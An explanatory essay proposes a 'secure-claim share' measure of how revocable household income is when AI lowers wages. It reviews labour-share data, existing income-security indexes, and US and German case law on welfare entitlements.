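# Measuring how much of a household's income could be taken away: owned capital, entitlements and discretionary transfers

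## Why the source of income matters once wages fall

The secure-claim share is the part of a household's income that comes from secure claims, which are rights to income that a court or registry will enforce and that nobody can end by an ordinary yearly decision. Dividends on shares the household owns count, but a grant that a legislature must approve again every year does not. The share is a constructed measure, not an official statistic. It is meant for an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) does so much of the work that many households can no longer live on their wages. Those households would have to rely on other income, and two incomes of the same size may differ greatly in how easily someone could take them away.

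Household income comes from work (wages and employer benefits), property (dividends, interest and rent) or transfers. Transfers are payments, such as public pensions and child benefits, for which the household gives nothing in exchange at the time.

A wage's main protection is the employer's need for the worker. The law adds rather little, at least in the United States, where employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to the official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the same month 3.4 million workers quit, presumably in many cases because they had found something better or expected to. The ability to leave gives a wage-earner much of the protection that a legal right gives an owner. But that protection depends on how much the next employer needs the worker, and it is very weak if a machine does the same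 work for less.

People can keep what they own without being useful to anyone. Property law protects the asset, and courts enforce the title of someone who has never worked as readily as anyone else's, though they do not maintain the asset's value. A transfer has no such protection unless a constitution or statute provides it. It lasts as long as enough voters and legislators support it.

### The labour share

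The labour share is the usual measure of how much an economy relies on wages. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis defines it as the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers in exchange for their labour. In the United States it is at or near its lowest recorded level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put it at 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. In November, The Tribune reported a preliminary third-quarter figure of 53.0%, again a record low. Both can be records only if the Bureau has since revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

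Labour's share of income depends heavily on how it is defined, so one can follow each series over time but not compare figures from different series. The Bureau's series covers the nonfarm business sector, about 76% of GDP in 2025, which excludes government, nonprofit institutions and farms. It counts benefits and employers' contributions as well as pay, and it assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. The Commerce Department has a wider measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, which fell from a peak of about 58% in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as Justin Lahart reports in *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, which the Hindustan Times carried in December. Part of that fall is an artefact, because partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their pay as business profit, and the Commerce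 Department counts it as profit. International Labour Organization figures put the share at 55.8% in the United States, 58% in the European Union and about 53% worldwide, with Switzerland at 71.1% and Ireland at 29.6%, according to Kıvanç (2026), in *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53*.

Only part of the income that workers do not receive goes to owners. The economist M. Ray Perryman, in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, cites estimates that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income cover wear on equipment and about 10 cents go to taxes. After those deductions, profits, interest and rents recently made up 22.6% of net income, up from about 17% in 2000. Income has shifted towards property, but by much less than the headline figure might suggest.

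AI has also not been the main cause of the record low. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom, although he sees nothing to stop the share from going below 50%. Karabarbounis, whom Lahart interviewed, thinks that AI could already be playing some part, because it can do tasks that highly paid people used to do. The record low is therefore weak evidence in the dispute over what advanced AI would do.

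### How far the share could fall

The case for a very large fall in wages comes from growth theory. Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) starts from the observation that capital and labour have so far depended on each other to be productive. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to use them. So when the rich save and the stock of machines grows, each machine earns less and each worker earns more, which keeps capital's share of income from rising indefinitely. Trammell and Patel put that share at between 20% and 40% in rich countries historically.

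Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In a competitive economy, if capital per worker grows by 1%, the return on capital falls relative to the wage by 1/σ per cent, so the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by about 1 − 1/σ per cent. Extra capital therefore raises this ratio if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one. If σ is 0.5, a 1% increase in capital per worker lowers the ratio by about 1%. If σ is 2, the same increase raises it by about 0.5%, and the ratio keeps rising as long as capital per worker grows.

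There is little disagreement about the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding of low substitutability between capital and labour is very robust for the United States. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to them by the economist Brian Albrecht, also puts most estimates of this elasticity of substitution well below one. Trammell and Patel claim that AI will raise it. Once robots and computers can make a close substitute for everything that people make, an additional robot needs no additional worker, it stays useful however many there are, and the share of income that goes to the owners of robots rises towards 1. This can happen even if people keep some jobs, as long as buyers regard the machine-made version as a fair replacement and do not shift their spending to the human-made one as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. A follow-up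 essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, adds that the labour share falls towards zero in every standard model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, takes the opposite view in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*. It notes that the US labour share stayed largely between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet arrived, and that workers who lost their jobs to machines generally moved to other jobs, some of which the new technology had created. ITIF expects the same pattern with AI. It also calculates that the labour share, starting from 57%, would have to fall to about 52% within one year to push tax revenue below its starting level, and to about 21% by the tenth year to keep revenue below that level, which it regards as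 close to implausible.

This reply to Trammell and Patel has two problems. First, they themselves stress the history, because they argue that AI would end the conditions that produced it, so past stability cannot settle the dispute. The answer depends on whether there will still be tasks that machines cannot do nearly as well as people, and the forecast that displaced workers will find new occupations assumes that there will be. Second, ITIF is defending the tax base, which can hold up even when wages fall. In its model the economy grows by a little over 4% a year. If the labour share fell to 21% by the tenth year, the treasury would collect as much as it did at the start, but total labour income would be down by more than two fifths. The state could still afford to pay people, but a household without a wage would also need to know whether the state would keep paying.

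Other work falls between the two positions or outside them. In the model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share dips as AI spreads and then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, or at about 60% if new tasks fully offset the automated ones. ITIF relies on the same mechanism but treats it as certain. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) passes on a thought experiment in which capital's share goes to zero because machines become so abundant that nobody can charge for them, any more than for air. The blog offers this as a reductio, not a prediction, but it shows how much the forecasts depend on assumptions about scarcity.

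### A falling share and a falling wage

Even if Trammell and Patel are right about the labour share, wages need not fall. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so if AI doubled output per worker, the average wage would fall only if the labour share fell by more than half, to below 26.4% on the Bureau's measure. Trammell and Patel concede in a later note that under full automation absolute wages "may even be very high".

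In two models from 2026, automation normally raises wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) splits the effect of AI on wages into a productivity effect, which is the gain in output per worker, and a displacement effect, which is the loss in labour's share of income. With the paper's baseline figures, the productivity effect is larger, so wages rise even as income shifts to capital. Wages fall in the limiting case where AI is a perfect substitute for workers and each unit of AI replaces a fixed number of them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the United States, but notes that wages could fall in some sectors and that inequality would grow.

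Present data show no collapse in wages either. Hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026 and rose by 1.0% over the year to the third. It has lagged behind productivity since the end of 2000, rising by 25% while productivity rose by 66%, by Lahart's figures. An indicator built for households that cannot live on wages therefore applies today only to people who already live without a wage, such as pensioners, though it describes a possible future for most people.

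### The argument for the indicator

With that distinction made, the reasoning behind the secure-claim share can be put as follows.

1. Wages fall so far that many households cannot live on them.
2. Those households live instead on claims, that is, on income from property and from transfers.
3. Claims differ in how easily somebody can end them.
4. So two households with equal incomes can differ in security.

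The first three steps of the argument are empirical. The fourth follows from the third for anybody who lives on claims, and the first two are meant to show that many people would, not only the retired and the rich. If wages do not fall, the argument is still valid but matters to far fewer households.

The first premise is a forecast, and the evidence for it is divided, as described above. The second is safer, since people without wages must live on something, but it leaves open which claims they would have, and most people today could not rely on property for income. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have zero or negative wealth, that 42% held no stocks in 2022, and that the poorer half of households own 1% of publicly traded shares. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth those poorer households do have, and Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house gains almost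 nothing from automation. Ownership also matters in formal models. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation lowers household consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership, heavy displacement of low-skilled workers and poor retraining, and raises it in one with broader ownership and stronger productivity. His rough diagnostic places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios.

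Without a change in policy, then, most of the replacement income would have to come as transfers. Three kinds of policy recur in the debate, and all three could provide a household with the same income. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which governments would usually finance from taxes. Universal basic capital gives every person assets of their own, often with limits on selling them. A public dividend is a payment to residents or citizens from the returns of a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

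The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can be tested only against the record of how often governments have cut transfers and public dividends and how often owners have lost their assets. States might seize shares about as readily as they cut grants, in which case the indicator would be measuring a legal formality. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts, because the state will no longer need to reward hard work and because people regard inherited capital income as less deserved than wages. If so, transfers would gain political support and large holdings of property would lose some. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, doubts that democracy would last, since states would come to depend less on human officials, soldiers and consent at roughly the same time as the labour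 share fell. That would endanger transfers first, but property could also be at risk because the same state runs the courts that enforce property rights.

### Two households on $30,000

Two households that each receive $30,000 a year and face the same prices for food, housing and energy look identical in a table of household incomes, but their income can come from different sources. One might own $750,000 of units in an investment fund that pays out 4% a year. The other might receive a grant for which the legislature has to appropriate the money every year.

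Suppose each household's payment then falls by a third, to $20,000, because the fund has a bad year and the legislature has a deficit. The first household still has its units. It can sell a few to make up the difference or wait for the payout to recover, and it could sue if the fund's managers kept money they owed to the unit-holders. The second household has nothing to sell, and it has no grounds to sue because the legislature was free to vote any sum or none. The first household's advantage is that no ordinary vote can end its claim, however much or little control over the underlying capital comes with it. Its income may well fluctuate more than a popular grant does, and if the payout fell because the fund lost value, any units it sells will fetch less.

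The secure-claim share, meaning income from secure claims divided by total household income, is 100% for the first household and zero for the second. A household with $12,000 in dividends and $18,000 in grants would score 40%. A household that earned the whole $30,000 in wages would also score zero, because an employer can end a wage. That score would be misleading today for an electrician with several firms competing to hire her, because the measure does not count the protection she gets from being needed. It would describe her position accurately only once the firms stopped competing.

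## Existing measures of income sources and economic security

Economists and officials already measure parts of the difference between the household with the fund units and the household with the grant. Some of their measures show where income comes from, while others show how badly a loss of income would hurt a household or how likely the household is to become poor.

### The Economic Agency Index

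The existing measure most similar to the secure-claim share is the Economic Agency Index, which David Shapiro, a writer and lecturer on AI and the economy, proposed in 2025. His essay *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps* divides a region's household income into wages, property returns and transfers, using figures that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes for every county. If wages fell from 70% to 50% of a county's income while transfers rose sharply, Shapiro would read that as a collapse in the demand for labour. He also wants governments to treat the index as a target and to reduce transfers by raising wages and dividends.

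The essay contains no formula. Shapiro gave a provisional one in a lecture the same year, *Post-Labor Economics Lecture 03*:

raw score = P + βW − T

P, W and T are the shares of income from property, wages and transfers, and β is a positive weight below one. Shapiro does not want to penalize wages, since he expects 20% to 50% of today's work to survive automation, but he weights them less than property because he thinks automation will make them volatile. He then rescales the result to a range of 0 to 100.

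Neither the essay nor the lecture gives a value for β or a rule for the rescaling, so any worked example needs two assumptions that are not Shapiro's. Suppose β is 0.5 and the scale is linear, from 0 for a region whose income is all from transfers to 100 for one whose income is all from property. The score is then 50 × (1 + P + βW − T), which simplifies to 100P + 75W because the three shares add up to one. Each percentage point of income adds one point to the score if it comes from property, 0.75 points if from wages, and nothing if from transfers.

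Two of the mixes in the table come from Spence's *The Automation Paradox*, a newsletter summary of Shapiro's ideas. Spence puts the present American mix at about 60% wages, 20% property and 19% transfers (rounded here to 20%). According to Spence, post-labour economics aims for 60% from property, 20% from wages and the rest from transfers. The last row swaps the property and transfer shares in this target mix.

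| Income mix | Property | Wages | Transfers | Score (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States today, roughly | 20% | 60% | 20% | 65 |
| Post-labour target | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75 |
| Target with property and transfers swapped | 20% | 20% | 60% | 35 |

The ten-point gap between today's mix and the target depends on β. It equals 20 × (1 − β), so it would be 15 points if β were 0.25 and zero if β were 1, when a dollar of wages would count as much as a dollar of dividends.

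If the 60% in the last row is a pension that the constitution guarantees, so that no ordinary majority can remove it, the region scores 35. It also scores 35 if the 60% is a one-off grant that nobody has promised to repeat, because Shapiro counts anything that taxes pay for directly as a transfer, from Social Security to a universal basic income. But he counts a payment from a state-run investment fund as property, even if the government helps to manage the fund. If the 60% came as a public dividend from such a fund, the region would score 95, even if the legislature could cancel the dividend the following year.

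This is odd, because the risk of losing a transfer is one of Shapiro's reasons for the minus sign. In the lecture he warns that either political party might cut a programme its recipients rely on, and he mentions people who lost their Social Security for years after officials wrongly recorded them as dead. His other objections are that a uniform cash payment distorts local markets, weakens price signals and requires higher taxes or more debt. These have no bearing on whether a pensioner can count on next year's money, though they may be good arguments against large transfers. The minus sign makes sense in a measure of how much a region lives on income from ownership, but a measure of security shouldn't count a guaranteed pension as a negative.

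Because the formula uses shares, a government can also raise the score by making people poorer. A region where the average household receives $10,000 from property and $20,000 in transfers scores 33. If the government cuts the transfers to $5,000 without replacing them, the score rises to 67 while income falls by half. The secure-claim share has the same fault, since cutting insecure income always raises the fraction that is secure. A share should therefore be reported with a second figure that depends on the amount of money.

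The county data are the index's main practical advantage. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, used the same source for *Great Transfermation* (2024) and found that transfers grew from 8.2% of Americans' personal income in 1970 to 17.6% in 2022. With β at 0.5, that change alone would have lowered the national score by 7 to 9.4 points, depending on whether the share of wages or property income fell to offset it. The group's county series begins in 1969, so anyone could calculate local scores going back half a century.

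But the data do not quite fit Shapiro's definition of property income, which includes capital gains. Official personal income excludes gains and losses on assets, as the economic modelling firm REMI explains in *Data Sources and Estimation Procedures* (2017). The county figures also lack detail. In *As a measure of economic well-being, per capita personal income ain't what it used to be*, the Indiana Business Research Center regrets that regional statistics do not show residents' dividends, royalties and property rents separately. One could calculate something close to Shapiro's index, but it would not show whether a county's property income came mainly from rents or dividends.

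Chicago Policy Review's *The Case for an Economic Well-Being Index* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier well-being indexes partly to a lack of institutional backing, and recommends that any new index have clear documentation and open data. Shapiro's index would meet the open data requirement. But until he sets β and specifies the rescaling, two analysts could apply his method correctly and publish different scores for the same county.

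### Whether rich and poor draw on different sources

If property provides 20% of a county's income, every household may get a fifth of its income from property, or a few families may own all the property. Shapiro proposes a companion measure to distinguish these cases, the Inclusive Capital Income Ratio, but the economist Marco Ranaldi had already introduced a more exact one in *Income Composition Inequality* (2020). His income-factor concentration index measures how far the rich and the poor live on different kinds of income.

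To calculate it, one ranks everybody from poorest to richest by total income and adds up capital income along the ranking, as a fraction of all income. This gives a curve, which one compares with two hypothetical curves. The equal-mix curve shows what would happen if everybody had the same proportions of capital and labour income. The full-separation curve shows a society in which the richest people receive all the capital income and no wages, while everybody below them lives on wages alone. If A is the area between the equal-mix curve and the actual curve, and B is the area between the equal-mix curve and the full-separation curve, the index is

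I = A / B

It equals 0 when everybody has the same mix of capital and labour income, and 1 when the rich receive only capital income and the poor only labour income. It would be negative, down to −1, if the poor lived on capital and the rich on wages. With only two groups, a poorer and a richer half, the formula simplifies to 1 − α/y, where α is the poorer half's share of all capital income and y is its share of all income, as long as y is smaller than labour's share of income. In one of Ranaldi's illustrations, the poorer half has 25% of all income but only 12% of capital income, so the index is 1 − 0.12/0.25 = 0.52.

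The index does not measure income inequality. In *New Capitalism II* (2025), Branko Milanović, an economist who has worked with Ranaldi, gives the example of three people who receive $150, $60 and $3, each of them a third from capital. The index is zero, although the richest has 50 times as much as the poorest. If AI doubled everybody's capital income, they would have $200, $80 and $4, and the ratios between them would not change. Ranaldi proves more generally that a rise in capital's share of income raises the Gini coefficient of income inequality only if the index is above zero. The index can therefore help forecast whether inequality in a country would rise if AI moved income from workers to owners.

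In practice, the index of how much rich and poor differ in their sources of income is above zero nearly everywhere. Ranaldi and Milanović (2021), in *Capitalist systems and income inequality*, used 302 household surveys from 47 countries between 1995 and 2018 and found that countries where these sources differ more also tend to have more unequal incomes. Latin America fits this pattern well, but the Nordic countries do not. Norway scores 0.78, not far below Egypt's 0.84, though its incomes are much more evenly distributed.

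Explanations for the Nordic exception depend on how one classifies pensions. According to Ranaldi and Milanović, the exception becomes weaker when capital income includes pensions from savings that the government largely requires people to make. In his later essay, Milanović attributes the exception mainly to private pensions, which he counts as capital income, because they leave many old people living on capital and most workers living on wages. These accounts conflict, and the classification itself is unsettled. A reader who commented under the essay pointed out that Finnish debt statistics have traditionally treated the assets of nominally private pension funds as public. If economists cannot agree whether a Finnish pension is capital income or state support, the word "capital" is a poor guide to how safe the pension is, and one would have to look at the law that governs it.

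The index has two further gaps as a measure of security. Milanović's version covers market income plus pensions, so it leaves out a family's grants and benefits. The index is also purely relative, so a country scores zero whether everybody gets half of their income from capital or everybody gets 1%. The second case is closer to the real world. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) estimate that only 27% of the world's population has more than $100 a year in capital income, up from 12% at the start of the century.

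The method is still useful here because, as Ranaldi notes, it works for any pair of income components. Secure claims could replace capital income, and all other income could replace wages. If the poorer half of a country had 25% of all income but only 5% of the income from secure claims, the two-group formula would give 0.8. This would show that secure income goes mostly to the richer half, which an average secure-claim share could not show.

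### Dependence on means-tested programmes

Since the 1990s, the US Department of Health and Human Services has reported to Congress on the percentage of the population that is dependent on welfare. It counts people as dependent if more than half of their family's income over a year comes from three programmes for people with low incomes: cash assistance for families, food assistance, and Supplemental Security Income for old and disabled people. The formal definition excludes benefits tied to work, which are hard to identify in the survey data.

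The department sorts income by whether a programme has a means test, which has little to do with how easily a government can end a payment. Supplemental Security Income is a statutory entitlement, owed to everyone who meets the conditions. Family cash assistance has not been an entitlement since Congress replaced the old programme with block grants to the states in 1996. The indicator adds the two together but leaves out Social Security pensions, which are also statutory. The indicator also improves when benefits fall. A family with $6,000 in wages and $9,000 in benefits gets 60% of its income from welfare and counts as dependent. If the state cuts the benefits to $5,000, the share falls to 45% and the family no longer counts as dependent, even though it has lost $4,000.

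The Levy Economics Institute of Bard College uses a broader measure of income than any described so far. Zacharias, Masterson and Rios-Avila (2024) add up a household's money earnings, its income from wealth, what it gains from government spending after taxes, and the value of its unpaid work at home. Income from wealth includes the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. This matters for security because somebody who owns a home outright needs less cash. But the Levy measure puts discretionary aid and guaranteed pensions in the same category, as Shapiro's index does.

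### Losses, buffers and the risk of poverty

Another group of measures tracks losses of income, whatever its source. The Economic Security Index, designed by the political scientist Jacob Hacker and his colleagues, is the share of Americans whose household's available income, adjusted for inflation and after out-of-pocket medical spending, falls by at least 25% in a year and who lack the liquid savings that year to make up for the loss. Calculating it requires surveys that follow the same people from one year to the next, because a single survey cannot show who has lost income.

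This index distinguishes the two households on $30,000 fairly well, but only in the year their payments are cut. When both payments fall by a third, both losses exceed the threshold, yet only the grant recipient counts as insecure, because the other household can sell fund units. In every earlier year, both households appear to have steady incomes and no sign of trouble, even if the legislature has been debating whether to end the grant. Hacker designed the index to record insecurity that people have actually experienced, so it is reasonable that it registers a loss only after it happens, but this means it can't be used as an advance warning.

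The *Geography of Asset Income Report* defines asset poverty as having too little net worth to cover three months of living expenses without any income from work. It cites an estimate that 77% of American households with low to moderate incomes are asset poor. A household can be asset poor without having suffered a loss. The test is simple and, unlike the measures based on income shares, compares resources with needs.

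Three months is a sensible period for a worker between jobs but far too short if the wages are not coming back. A household that spends $30,000 a year passes the test with $7,500 in savings, whereas the owner of the fund units needs $750,000 to draw $30,000 every year. The test also counts only wealth, so it classes a retired teacher with a constitutionally protected pension and no savings as asset-poor, but not a family with $8,000 in the bank and no claim to any future income.

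Development economists have gone furthest towards measuring a danger before it arrives. They define a household's vulnerability as expected poverty, meaning the probability that its consumption next year will fall below the poverty line:

v = Pr(c < z)

Here c is next year's consumption and z is the poverty line. Shubham Chaudhuri, Jyotsna Jalan and Asep Suryahadi developed a widely used version for Indonesia in 2002, using a single survey. They predicted each household's consumption from characteristics such as education, family size and location, then estimated how much consumption varies among households of that type. If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that c falls below z is Φ((ln z − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For a household whose expected log consumption is 0.2 above the log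 of the poverty line, with σ at 0.4, this gives Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. Analysts often call a household vulnerable if the figure exceeds 50%, so this one would not be classed as vulnerable.

The weakness is in estimating σ, because analysts with only one survey have to infer a household's future risk from present differences between similar households. That works for illness or a bad harvest, which affect some families and not others in any given year, but not for the repeal of a grant, which affects every recipient at once. In a year when the legislature pays everybody in full, the grant adds nothing to the variation between recipients, so the estimate includes no risk of losing it. Repeated surveys help only if they cover a year in which a legislature cut the payment. If there were a 5% chance each year that the grant would end, and recipients had no other income, their true vulnerability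 would be at least 5% however steady their consumption looked. Analysts have to estimate that probability from the record of what legislatures have done, because household surveys do not contain it.

### The missing combination

For a household that lives on claims, the table shows whether each measure covers where the income comes from, whether somebody could revoke it, and whether it is enough to live on. It also shows whether the measure responds to the price of essentials.

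| Measure | Source | Revocability | Level against need | Price of essentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Agency Index | Yes, three classes | No | No | No |
| Income-factor concentration index | Yes, capital and labour | No | No | No |
| Levy measure of well-being | Yes | No | No, a level without a threshold | No |
| Welfare dependence indicator | Partly, means-tested or not | No | No | No |
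| Economic Security Index | No | Only after a loss | No, compares with last year | Medical costs only |
| Asset poverty | No, wealth only | No | Yes, for three months | If analysts update the expenses |
| Vulnerability as expected poverty | No | Only if past data include a cut | Yes | If analysts update the poverty line |

No measure in the table records how revocable income is before a loss occurs. Some record the source of income and others compare income with what a household needs, but none does both. The secure-claim share and secure coverage are both needed to fill this gap. The secure-claim share sorts income by how hard it is to take away. Secure coverage divides income from secure claims by the current cost of an essential basket of food, housing, energy, water and basic medical care. A household whose only income is $5,000 a year in dividends, for example, has a secure-claim share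 of 100% but cannot pay its rent.

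## Sorting income by how hard it is to take away

Before anyone can calculate the secure-claim share or secure coverage, they have to decide which income counts as secure. Labels are of little help. A "dividend" can be a company's payout to its shareholders or a sum that a legislature votes each spring, and a "pension" can rest on a contract, a statute or a constitution. The classification constructed here relies instead on five questions about each source of income:

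1. Who, other than the recipient, can end it?
2. What procedure must they follow, and how large a majority do they need?
3. How much notice does the recipient get?
4. What remedy does the recipient have?
5. Does the income lapse if nobody acts?

The answers show whether a source meets the definition of a secure claim. Lapse needs a separate question because political deadlock protects some claims and ends others. If a parliament cannot agree, a child benefit under a permanent law continues, while a grant that needs a new appropriation stops.

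Advance notice of a cut gives a household time to find other income, but it does not make the claim secure, and it can be short. Retired US government employees were due a cost-of-living increase on 2 January 1986, but on 12 December 1985, three weeks earlier, the president signed a budget law suspending it. The retirees argued in court that the increase had belonged to them since 1 December, and they lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 legal analysis, *Social Security Reform*.

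### Nine sources of income

The table ranks claims from strongest to weakest. The ranking is typical of a country with working courts, but a particular claim may belong higher or lower.

| Source | Who can end it, and how | Notice | Remedy | Lapses if nobody acts? | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly held assets | The state, by expropriation; creditors, through a court | Usually the length of the proceedings | Suit for the asset or compensation | No | Yes |
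| Restricted personal account | As above; a statute can also change the withdrawal rules | Until the new law takes effect | Suit for the asset, but rarely against new rules | No | Yes |
| Units in a pooled fund | As above; managers can cut the payout but not cancel the units | Depends on the fund's rules | Suit against managers who break their duties | No | Yes |
| Constitutional entitlement | A majority large enough to amend the constitution | Usually long | Constitutional court | No, but the amount may fall behind prices | Yes, up to the guaranteed minimum |
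| Accrued pension | An insolvent employer; for some public pensions, a legislature | Varies | Suit under the contract, if there is one | No, but the fund may run short | Only if a contract or constitution protects it |
| Statutory entitlement | An ordinary majority, by amending the law | Whatever the new law allows | Hearing and suit while the law stands, almost none against its repeal | Usually not | Borderline |
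| Yearly appropriation | An ordinary majority, in the budget | Until the budget year ends | None for next year's money | Yes | No |
| Executive grant | A minister or official | Often none | At most, a challenge to the procedure | Usually | No |
| Charity | The donor | None | None without an enforceable promise | Yes | No |

Directly held assets come first because only an expropriation or a creditor can end the owner's claim. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay compensation for private property it takes for public use. But ownership protects the asset better than the income, because a legislature can raise the tax on dividends by an ordinary majority.

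A restricted personal account holds assets in one person's name and limits sales or withdrawals. These limits can protect holders from a bad decision in a hard month and from lenders who would accept the account as security. The account still ranks slightly below direct ownership because the legislature can tighten the limits, and because assets are probably easier to seize from a few large account providers than from millions of owners, as some governments found when they seized private pension savings.

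The table has no row for public dividends because their security depends on the law that governs them. A dividend belongs with pooled funds if residents hold registered units in the state's fund, but with yearly appropriations if the legislature sets the amount each year, as Alaska's does, no matter how much the fund is worth.

Accrued pensions vary the most in how hard they are to take away. An American teacher retired under a state law that promised $1,500 "annually and for life". The state later cut this to $500, and the Supreme Court upheld the cut in 1937. It presumed that a statute sets a policy the legislature can change, rather than creating a contract. In the same decade, the court struck down an attempt by Congress to cancel government insurance policies for which former soldiers had paid monthly premiums, because these policies were contracts and therefore property.

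Statutory entitlements fit the definition of a secure claim only if it is read literally. The legislature doesn't have to renew them each year, but the majority that passes the budget can amend them in any year and may do so in a budget law, as happened to the federal retirees. The simplest solution is to calculate two secure-claim shares, a strict one that excludes statutory entitlements and a broad one that includes them. The difference between them is the fraction of a household's income that depends on the legislature not changing the law.

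### Why a welfare benefit is not property in American law

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and became eligible for an old-age benefit from Social Security, the federal pension programme, in November 1955. The following July, the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It then stopped his benefit under a 1954 law that withdrew Social Security from people deported on such grounds. A lower court ruled that Nestor had an accrued property right in the benefit, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling by one vote in Flemming v. Nestor (1960).

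Justice Harlan, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that benefits depend on a worker's earnings record and not on taxes paid, so a pensioner is not like somebody who has bought an annuity. He added that Congress had reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision" of the Social Security Act, and thought that a programme meant to run indefinitely needed this flexibility. The Constitution would bar a cut only if it were "patently arbitrary" and had no rational justification.

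Congress probably could not give up this power. Bills introduced in 2005 would have given retirees certificates guaranteeing their benefits for life. The Congressional Research Service doubts that courts would treat such a guarantee as a contract, and one Congress cannot stop the next from repealing an ordinary law. A US law declaring an AI dividend permanent would therefore not make it a secure claim. The government can bind itself much more firmly when it borrows or sells insurance, so a bond that pays $1,000 a year is safer than a law that promises the same amount.

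Four years after Nestor lost his case, Reich (1964) argued in *The New Property* that government had become a major source of wealth, through benefits, public jobs, contracts, subsidies, television channels and taxi licences. This wealth was replacing private property, partly because people paid social-insurance taxes with money they could otherwise have saved. Yet the courts had often treated it as a gift, which the state could withdraw at will or attach any condition to. Reich held that property is "the creation of law", which implies that judges could protect a benefit much as they protect land. According to the Cato Institute's summary, he wanted judges to presume that holders were entitled to keep what they had, at least until a formal hearing.

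The Supreme Court partly accepted Reich's view in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970). Before stopping welfare payments, New York City gave recipients seven days to request a review and send in a written statement, but no chance to appear in person. One of the plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for a drug addiction that he said he did not have. Justice Brennan's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) describes welfare as a "statutory entitlement" for people who qualify, and requires officials to let recipients state their case orally and question hostile witnesses before payments end. In a footnote quoting Reich, Brennan suggested that it might be realistic to regard such entitlements as more like property than a gratuity.

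A hearing protects people against mistakes about the facts. DeJesus could have used one to show that he took no drugs, but a hearing would not have helped him if New York had abolished the programme, because no fact would have been in dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this limit the following year in Richardson v. Belcher (1971). It repeated its conclusion from the Nestor case and upheld a law that had reduced a disabled man's benefit from $330 to $225 a month because he also received workers' compensation. The legal scholar David Super concludes in *A New New Property* (2013) that procedural rights have done little for poor people and that Reich's main aim of giving recipients of public assistance the security of landowners remains unmet.

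### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Germans in need have a right to a subsistence minimum that an ordinary majority cannot repeal. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld this right when it reviewed Hartz IV, the basic benefit, which had started in 2005 at €345 a month for a single adult in western Germany. The court held that everyone in need is entitled to the means for physical survival and some participation in social, cultural and political life. It derived the right from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity together with its commitment to a social state, and said the right is not "subject to the legislature's disposal". Most amendments to the German constitution need a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Article 79 forbids any amendment that touches the principles behind these two provisions.

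The legislature still sets the level of the minimum. The court required it to estimate people's needs openly by the end of 2010, using reliable figures and a plausible method, and left the old rates in force in the meantime. Recipients could claim money directly under the constitution only for recurrent special needs that the standard rate did not cover. In 2014 the court accepted the new calculation and said that judges should step in only where the legislature's approach is clearly defective, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*. A German government therefore cannot abolish the benefit, but it has some room to let it shrink.

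The state can also reduce one person's benefit. In a case before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, a warehouse clerk had told an employer proposed by the job centre that he would rather work in sales. The job centre cut his benefit by 30%, and by 60% after he failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. According to the court's summary of its ruling, *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), the court accepted reductions of 30%, provided that officials can make exceptions for extreme hardship and restore the money once the recipient cooperates. It rejected reductions of 60% and 100% because the government had no good evidence that they worked. It also held that the longer a sanction has been in force, the stronger the evidence for it must be.

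A single person receives €563 a month in 2026, according to tuenews (2026), so a 30% sanction leaves €394. Even that amount is not guaranteed, because the court allowed complete suspension when someone refuses, without good reason, a real job that would support them. A new law, in force since 1 July 2026, makes the duties to cooperate more binding, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Reform of the basic security benefits for jobseekers comes into force* (2026). The law provides for full withdrawal after repeated breaches and has revived the constitutional dispute, according to *German Welfare Overhaul Wins Public Backing as Tougher Sanctions Come into Force* (2026).

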